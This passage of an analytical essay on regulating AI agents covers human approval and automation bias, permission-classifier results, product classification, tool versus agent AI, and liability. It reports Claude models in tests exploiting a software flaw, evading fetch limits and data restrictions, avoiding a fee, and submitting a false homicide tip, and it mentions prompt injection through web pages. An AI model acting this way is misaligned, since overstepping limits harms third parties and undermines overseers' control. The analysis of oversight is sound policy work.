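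The weekly sample is a weak check for infrequent errors. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them were wrong, and the physician checked 20 at random, the sample would include a wrong prescription in fewer than one in five weeks. It would be better at detecting a sudden failure, such as an update that made a third of the prescriptions wrong.

The stages, as Becker's describes them, also depend on the number of patients. A better trigger for loosening oversight would be how often the physicians had to correct the AI. If they changed 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, a physician should still approve the 101st patient's prescription.

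Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In one respect this gives the AI less autonomy than the acne pilot does, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But an error in renewing a drug for a chronic illness could do more harm than an unsuitable cream, and a scale of autonomy alone would not reflect that difference.

### Do scales blur duties?

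A company needs to know before launch what the law requires of it, and a court needs to tell whether the company complied. A single line at least gives both one question to answer. With a grid, a developer can argue that its product is less directive than the regulator thinks, that the consequences are milder, or that a supervising doctor reduces both. Companies with similar products may end up with different duties because one had better lawyers. A user harmed by an agent graded "moderate" may also struggle to work out what protection that grade should have provided.

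Defenders of scales can reply that single lines invite just as much argument. Lawyers dispute whether a trader who approves a machine's price has intervened, whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and when only one treatment is "clinically appropriate". Winning such a dispute is also worth more under a single line. Suppose device regulation costs a company $600,000 and an exemption costs nothing. Rewording the output to qualify for the exemption would save $600,000. If the cost rose in three equal steps across the FDA's four activity positions, rewording the output to move down one position would save $200,000, and the product would usually still be subject to some duties.

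This reply is convincing for duties that vary in amount, such as the number of test cases, the size of a clinical study or the share of outputs that someone reviews. It doesn't work for permissions, because a firm either needs a licence to manage a client's money or it doesn't, and a driver must know whether they may read a book at the wheel. A scale can still coexist with a single line, as in road traffic, where there are six SAE levels but one main legal threshold.

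Singapore's framework similarly suggests both grading an agent's overall risk and requiring approval before particular actions. A regulator that adopts such a scheme must still define its categories. After Utah's 100th patient, for example, a physician sees each prescription only once it has taken effect, and the FDA's four positions do not make clear whether that is supervised or autonomous action.

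## Does human approval change the outcome?

Regulators differ in how much legal weight they give a person's review. The FDA leaves some medical software unregulated partly because a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations, whereas ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic even if a trader approved the machine's price. How much weight review deserves depends partly on whether it improves outcomes. Reviewers improve the outcome when they reject a wrong proposal and worsen it when they reject a right one, so the most useful comparison is between the software with a reviewer and the software alone.

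### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

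The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the second, and its leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. The planted errors lowered the second group's scores, but the physicians did not simply copy them. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the faulty ones.

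In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right alone and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

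These numbers are small, but they pose a problem for the FDA's independent review criterion. Citations help doctors who can tell when a source doesn't support the answer, but a citation that only looks relevant can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer 67 times when CORA had been right, so letting them decide lowered overall accuracy. It could still be worthwhile if the 31 errors they avoided were much more dangerous than the 67 they made, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how dangerous errors are.

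Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the rest.

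Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist, so it doesn't contradict the much higher figures for cases where the AI was wrong.

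The evidence is less clear on how doctors behave with their own patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But nobody had planted errors in that output, so the trial can't show how often doctors would have caught them.

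### How people answer an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests in their everyday work. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, just as it did not for the loan officers who usually agreed with the credit score. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. Plans arrive less often, and each describes a whole piece of work. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

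Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

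Planted errors are more informative than acceptance rates because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

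The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their approval would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Even so, the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real developers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

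Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats, and 7% approved everything. But they knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Both conditions would have helped them, because people do better when they expect trouble.

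Dangerous commands are rare at work, which makes them harder to notice. In the laboratory study *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Unnecessary actions can look helpful, which is a further difficulty for everyday users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each.

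Another group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules could have settled many decisions, but the group chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. As a result, their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually.

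Some of this was reasonable. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was away.

Failures of review also appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

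### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Review by a professional with a legal duty to decide can also become a formality. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of the US health insurer. A program called PXDX flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches.

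According to the investigation, Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said signing off on 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple tool that matched codes on common, low-cost procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients could also appeal. The point about care is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may have to pay for it.

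If Cigna is right that the program only matched codes, a doctor had little to judge. If the claims did need medical judgement, 1.2 seconds was far too short to exercise it. Either way, the doctor's approval did not affect the result, and the refusals were in effect automated decisions.

Leaders of a US House committee asked Cigna for information in May 2023, and policyholders in California filed a class action that July. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law specifies what the reviewer must consider, including the patient's medical history, but sets no minimum review time, so a licensed professional could still refuse care after a very brief review.

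### When review works

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers and policymakers tell users to double-check an agent's work but rarely give them the means to do so. Several experiments support this by showing that the same kind of reviewer does better under better conditions.

One condition for human approval to change the outcome is that the approver has the relevant information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each answer 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called "report" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted,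 so someone shown only the last step would see no reason to refuse.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
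| The same facts, organised around the likely result | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, because the statistical range for that comparison includes the possibility of no effect. Reviewers also took twice as long to read the better information as the short description, and they refused slightly more of the safe requests.

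Information from an independent source can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The result favours human review, but it also suggests that other software can do some of the checking, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode.

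Even the wording of a warning can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells with an AI's help. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants who had learned that it was wrong 20% of the time erred in 13% of cases, compared with 20% for those who had learned that it was right 80% of the time and 29% for those who had learned neither.

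Feedback does not always help reviewers recognize software errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those sensitive and those insensitive to a drug. The physicians struggled to learn that the sorting was wrong, even though they saw the outcome of each treatment and those outcomes were enough to show it. Reviewers may need someone to tell them plainly that the software made a mistake.

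Reviewers need the power to refuse. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm* (2023), the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length a program predicted. The company said the program was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But an employee with such a target has a strong reason to agree with the prediction, however carefully they read the file.

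### The cost of careful review

Review under good conditions takes time, which is scarce when an agent asks often. As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of which are harmful. That makes 40 harmful requests in a month of 20 working days. For careful and hurried review, the table uses the detection rates and times for the best and worst displays, respectively, in Hossain and colleagues' study. For habitual review, it uses the 5% rate that Anthropic measured late in a session and assumes three seconds per click.

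| | Careful | Hurried | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 33 seconds | 16 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time per day | 110 minutes | 53 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Harmful requests caught | 76% | 45% | 5% |
| Harmful requests let through per month | About 10 | 22 | 38 |

Careful review prevents 28 more harmful actions a month than habitual clicking, but takes 100 more minutes a day. At the rate in the study, careful reviewers would also refuse about 28 safe requests a day. The 76% is probably too high, because half the requests in that study were harmful, compared with one in a hundred here.

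Few people will spend nearly two hours a day on careful review, so a rule that requires approval for everything will usually produce results closer to the last column. Suppose instead that a filter sends the reviewer only 20 requests a day, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer spends two minutes on each, or 40 minutes in total. At the same 76% detection rate, about 13 harmful actions a month would get through. That is nearly as good as carefully reviewing all 200 requests, and it takes just over a third of the time.

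*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending that reviewer more requests can make a system less safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Safety then depends on the filter that selects those actions, because nobody reviews the harmful actions it misses.

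### Ben Green's objection

If reviewers often fail, requiring human review might do more harm than not requiring it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect.

In Green's view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a program that is too inaccurate or unfair to run by itself, because a person will nominally make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

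The best reply is that imperfect review can still be better than the likely alternative. If an agency is going to use software to decide benefits claims anyway, a caseworker who catches a third of its wrongful refusals spares many people an appeal. A caseworker can also notice facts that nobody entered into the system, and someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person. A legislature that requires human oversight can also require the software to be accurate.

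Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that exempt a system because a person reviews its output, as the FDA's fourth criterion and California's privacy regulations do. It is weaker against the EU AI Act, which keeps its other requirements in place. His demand for evidence is sound in both cases, and an organisation could produce much of it from its own records.

### Measuring an approval step

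The simplest measure is the time a reviewer spends on each item. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the file. A long average is weaker evidence of review, because a reviewer may leave a request open during lunch, so the organisation should also record which documents the reviewer opened. It should check the spread of times too, since hundreds of two-second approvals and a few long investigations can average 30 seconds.

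The refusal rate is useful mainly alongside the outcomes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected an AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and their final answer was right in only 33 of the 104. More refusals would have made the results worse. But a team that has approved 10,000 requests without a refusal should have to show that they all deserved approval. A refusal rate that falls steadily during each shift is a clearer warning, unless the requests also become safer.

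The most direct way to measure a reviewer's effect is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. A company could add one harmful request to the 200 that its reviewer handles each day and set the software to discard it if the reviewer approves it. The planted requests must resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who reliably stops an order to delete everything may still approve sending the full invoices to the auditor.

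After a month, the reviewer would have seen 20 planted requests. Catching 15 of them would suggest a true detection rate between about 50% and 90%, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish careful review from approving requests out of habit. If the company also counted how many safe requests the reviewer refused and ran the software on the same cases without a reviewer, it would know whether the approval step prevents more harm than it causes.

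## Can a general-purpose agent be held to one category?

A company can plant realistic errors to test a reviewer only if it knows what job the agent does, and a general-purpose agent has no fixed job. The same assistant might compare mortgages, explain a blood test and pay a plumber in one day. Many sector rules classify a product by its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it, but the maker of such an assistant has named either no purpose or thousands.

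### Does the agent need a category?

Perhaps the law can leave the agent unclassified, because it already attaches duties to uses. A van's owner, for example, needs a licence to carry paying passengers and must follow hygiene rules to deliver food, but neither requirement applies when moving a sofa. Similarly, an employer that uses a general assistant to rank job applicants must rank them lawfully, and a firm that uses one to manage clients' money has a portfolio manager's duties. The EU AI Act partly works this way, since a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider.

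Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, takes a similar view of tort law. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that tort law needs targeted refinements to deal with AI agents, and that lawyers are too quick to assume AI is uniquely disruptive.

This approach works well when an organisation chooses the use, but badly when a private person can change the use by typing another sentence. A hospital that connects a language model to its patient records knows that it is providing medical care. A patient who asks an assistant how much insulin to take is also using it for a medical purpose, but the patient is not a business with professional duties, and the maker can say that it sells a general assistant. The maker also may not know about the medical use, whereas the van's owner knows whether the passengers are paying.

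Osmond and Jego object more fundamentally that a fixed intended purpose cannot describe an agent. They consider all of an agent's intermediate actions inherently unforeseeable to the developer because the agent works out its steps as it goes. But they also argue in the same paper that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose. The two claims are compatible only in a weaker form. For example, a developer cannot predict which files an agent will open, but can decide whether it can delete them. This kind of limit does little to restrict the agent's purpose once it has a web browser, because it can then use the same few tools to deal with a brokerage, a pharmacy and a government office.

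Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act tacitly makes a related assumption, that developers can define a system's boundaries at release and that its risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. But a general agent's boundaries and risks can both change within hours.

### Changed settings and drifting conversations

Suppose a small company's AI assistant prepares payments to suppliers, and the owner approves each one. On a busy Friday the owner turns off the approval requests. By Monday the assistant has paid 30 invoices, one of them fraudulent. The software hasn't changed since Thursday, when it only recommended payments. Programmers can turn off approval requests in Claude Code with a key press.

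A regulator that classifies the product before sale could go by its mildest, strongest or default setting, but each has a drawback. If the regulator uses the mildest, it ignores what happened over the weekend. If it uses the strongest, it treats every cautious customer's assistant as if it acted alone. If it uses the default, a software update can change the category, as it would have when Anthropic made auto mode the default.

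The better solution is to classify the agent's setting rather than the agent itself. Under the UK's scheme for automated vehicles, a commuter's immunity depends on whether the self-driving feature is on, so nobody has to decide whether the car as a whole is "self-driving". An agent would need a reliable record of its setting at each moment and of what each approval covered, since accepting one plan can authorise a long series of actions.

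A conversation can move from one regulatory category to another without any change of mode, as in the earlier example of a patient who asks about insulin. A client with 40,000 euros in savings might begin by asking what a bond fund is and end by asking, "Which one would you pick for me?" If the client then replies "fine, buy it" and the assistant has access to a brokerage account, the assistant's next output is an order. The legal duties change in distinct steps even though the conversation becomes more directive gradually.

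The assistant's memory makes the change harder to see. If the client mentioned in May what a new roof would cost, the assistant might reply in September that "a money market fund is usually sensible". Someone who read only that message would take it for general information, although the assistant had chosen it to fit the client's plans. A regulator therefore has to judge an answer together with what the assistant knew about the client.

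The assistant might be able to do some of this itself. The Regulatory Review describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors for "Law-Following AIs", agents for high-stakes settings that would refuse illegal actions. They expect future agents may be able to identify the applicable law and seek help in difficult cases. Such an assistant could notice that its next answer would be regulated advice. But if its provider had no licence, it would still have to refuse or refer the client to an authorised firm. Many people ask a chatbot because they have no adviser, so a refusal could leave them without advice.

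### Advice that another program carries out

A recommendation may also go to another program rather than a person. Suppose a letting agency uses one program to screen applicants and another to write to them. When the first outputs "decline", the second sends a refusal. The company that sells the screening program can say it only sells recommendations, but no person receives them.

A program that forwards every "decline" passes it on more reliably than any of the customers in *Vartuli* would, so the screening output should count as an action, whatever its supplier calls it. But the supplier may not know how its output will be used. A company that sells access to a language model sends the same kind of text to an app that displays it and to one that executes it.

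Ordinary writing can also become an instruction when an agent reads it. If a web page tells visitors to order the premium version, a human shopper sees an advertisement, but an agent may place the order. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work The Regulatory Review also covers, warns that hidden or malicious instructions in web content could trick agents into making purchases their users did not want. The attacker has only written text, but the shopper loses money just as they would from an unauthorised order. A rule based only on the form of the output would class this attack as advice.

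The letting agency's two programs may also come from different companies. The screening company could then say it only advises, and the company that sends the letters could say it only follows its customer's settings. Trading law partly addresses this problem, because ESMA holds the firm that executes an algorithmic order responsible. For the AI Act, Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission would treat combined systems as one. This would stop a supplier from splitting a risky product into two parts that each look harmless.

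It is less helpful when the user combines the parts. A customer who connects a personal AI agent to a Robinhood account creates a combination that neither company designed or tested. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular set of tools and surroundings, and conclude that risk management must continue after deployment. That advice is sound for a bank, but an individual investor has neither the documents nor the skills to follow it.

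### Research that requires acts

Even an agent that only recommends may have to act to find out what to recommend. To compare car insurance, an assistant must send the user's name, address and driving history to perhaps ten insurers, because insurers do not quote a price without this information. The user asked for a recommendation and has bought nothing, but ten companies now have the user's details and some may start calling.

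Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes real cases of models taking actions while working toward an answer. The company found that Claude models had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and evaded limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model helping with a researcher's statistics project obtained data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. The researcher might have taken this for background reading.

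Forbidden acts are hard to list in advance. During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved homicide through a police web form. Its task was to think up and perform example tasks on random web pages, so it was allowed to do more than read. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

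The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the damage, but detection was slow. The tip was dated 18 July, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) added that 20 visa applications were also filed on a US government website during tests, and that officials had not processed any of them when they came to light.

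One remedy is to let a research agent read but not write, a difference that Singapore's framework already treats as relevant to risk. On the web, though, reading and writing can work the same way, since a search box and a police tip form both send typed text to a server. But a search engine only returns results, while an officer may spend a day on the tip. A useful rule would therefore depend on whether someone is likely to rely on the message as a genuine statement or request. Under that rule, a weather search is reading, and a request for an insurance quote is an act that the user should have approved.

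Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This precaution is sensible for tests, which can often use saved copies of websites, but an assistant that has to find today's insurance prices needs live access.

### Tool AI and the pressure to act

Developers could avoid many of these problems by building systems that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was criticising a research group that worried about the dangers of very advanced AI, and he thought it had overlooked "tool AI".

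*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate, from an existing data set, which action would best achieve some measurable aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. A system asked to prevent human suffering might find two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases. The user of a tool would see the first plan and reject it.

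Karnofsky's everyday example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the person. But his definition requires more than giving advice. A program that displays only "sell these shares" would not qualify, because the user sees no alternatives or likely consequences. In this respect his tool resembles the software that US device law exempts when doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. It also shares that software's weakness, because people who can reject a plan to kill everyone may still miss one harmful step among 4,000.

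The definition also refers to an existing data set. A tool in this sense doesn't collect information, so even the assistant that requests insurance quotes would fall outside the definition.

The writer Gwern Branwen criticized the proposal in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued, among other things, that a system that waits for people is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Suppose an agent needs five seconds for each of 30 steps, and a person takes ten minutes on average to notice and approve each one. The approvals add five hours to a task that would otherwise take two and a half minutes, so a company that removes them finishes far sooner than a competitor that keeps them.

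Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on, whereas a pure tool must work with what it is given. This applies even if people only want advice from the system. An assistant that can run a program to test its answer will usually give better programming advice than one that can't.

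Developments in programming mostly support Branwen's view, since Claude Code now normally acts by default and experienced users approve fewer of its actions individually. However, programmers can often undo a bad edit, so mistakes harm them less than they would harm an investor or a patient. In the survey for the Mills review, UK adults were considerably more willing to use a financial tool that made recommendations than one that acted by itself.

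Regulation can also slow the move from advice to action. UpDoc's language model apparently talks to patients but cannot choose an insulin dose, which probably made the product much easier to clear. Branwen's economic argument is therefore strongest where errors do little harm or can be reversed and no regulator requires evidence before a product may act. A legislature that exempts advice should still expect companies to let their products act later, often through an update to software that people already use.

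### Disclaimers and terms of use

Companies that do not want to be responsible for every use of a product try to define its purpose in writing. They may label an answer "not financial advice" or prohibit customers from using an assistant to choose employees. Such statements can inform users, which was the FCA's aim when it asked AI providers for clearer disclaimers. Companies can also use them to try to determine how the law classifies the product, and regulators have more reason to be sceptical of that.

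The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents, as well as its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

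Under the draft, prohibiting a high-risk use in the terms does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other material promotes that use. For example, a system would be high-risk if the company's terms ruled out recruitment but its website featured a customer who had used the system to shortlist 300 applicants in an evening.

DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm warns that this may set a high bar, because many providers advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the draft, human involvement, such as making the final choice, does not affect the classification, and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

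The Commission accepts that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside a system's intended purpose, yet it counts a foreseeable use as intended if the provider has not properly excluded it. Suppose small companies use two assistants equally often to rank CVs, but only the first assistant's provider has clearly excluded recruitment in every document. Applicants face the same risk from both assistants. Under this approach, however, the first provider's customers are misusing its product, while the second provider has put a high-risk system on the market.

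Clear exclusions can also spare the original provider from helping a company that adapts the system to a high-risk use. The draft therefore gives providers a strong reason to keep their documents consistent and less reason to prevent the use. A provider that wants its exclusion to be followed could train the assistant to refuse to rank CVs, or could check samples of how people use it. Regulators should give an exclusion more weight if the provider enforces it.

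Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft because it had been unclear whether authorities could look beyond a provider's stated purpose. The draft lets them do so in part, by comparing the provider's statements with each other and with what the system can do. How customers actually use the system still matters less. A rule that put actual use first would have its own problem, since a provider could suddenly lose its classification because other people found a new use for its product.

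The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date.

American law varies in how much weight it gives disclaimers. The FDA's regulation on intended use lets the agency consider a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as the company's claims, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine the product's intended use. Colorado gives terms of use more weight, since they can help keep a conversational assistant outside its law on automated decisions. A disclaimer is most vulnerable when the company's conduct contradicts it, as AVCO's marketing did in *Vartuli*.

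### What a better definition would fix

A workable definition would classify each output instead of the product. An output would count as an action if it took effect outside the conversation before a person had a real chance to refuse it, or if it sent someone else a statement or request they were likely to rely on. That would resolve some of the failures, but others have little to do with wording:

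| Where the line fails | What the definition would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the permission setting | The category would follow the setting in use | Keeping reliable records of settings and approvals |
| A conversation drifts into instruction | An order would count as an action even if it followed a general question | Noticing personal advice in time, and finding someone licensed to give it |
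| A program receives the recommendation | The output would count as an action because no person could refuse it | Suppliers often can't see who or what receives their output |
| Different firms recommend and execute | Neither firm could describe the combined result as advice | Deciding which firm owes which duties |
| Research requires acts | Sensitive forms and requests for quotes would count as actions | The agent must still recognise them on unfamiliar websites |

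Better records would help with several of these problems. According to The Regulatory Review, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to work under documented authorisation. An investigator could then find out whether the owner of the small company had turned off approvals before the fraudulent payment, and what information the assistant had when it recommended a fund.

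Classifying each of an agent's outputs separately works better for rules that judge conduct than for rules that require approval before sale. A financial regulator can examine a recommendation after the client complains. Before a product has produced any outputs for patients, the FDA has to decide whether it may go on the market, so the agency still needs the maker to say what the product is for.

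## Who answers for what an agent does?

An agent's records can show exactly how a mistake happened without settling who should pay for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, cites a *Washington Post* column about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Few people would sue over $31, but the same kind of error can cost much more.

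Suppose a user asks a travel company's assistant for flights to a wedding on 12 June. The travel company built the assistant on another firm's language model and connected it to a third firm's flight-search tool. The assistant books flights for 12 July on the airline's website, using the user's saved card. The flights cost $3,000, and when the user notices the mistake a week later, the airline will no longer refund them.

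If the assistant had only recommended the July flights, the user would be at least partly responsible, since the date would have been on the screen before they paid. But the assistant booked the flights itself, so no person chose July, and each company involved can blame another. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US courts have set few precedents on who pays for damage caused by agents, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

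### Four candidates

The loss could fall on the user, the business that deploys the agent, the developer of the model or the gateway, meaning the system through which the agent's act takes effect. Each could have done something about the July booking:

| Candidate | How it could have prevented the mistake | What it could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Set a spending limit or required approval | How the assistant handles dates |
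| Travel company | Made the assistant display the dates and wait for approval | Why the model confused the months |
| Model developer | Trained and tested the model on dates | This user's plans and this booking |
| Gateway (the airline's website or the card issuer) | Asked the user to confirm a large purchase | That the wedding was in June |

The user chose to delegate the booking and would have saved time by doing so. But Pearson (2026) argues for a "negligence shield" for end users, because AI models are too unpredictable and complex for existing forms of liability to work well. Such a shield makes sense for errors that the user could not practically foresee. It would go too far if it also protected someone who gave an agent an unlimited card and ignored the confirmation email, since spending limits and notifications are among the few controls an ordinary user has.

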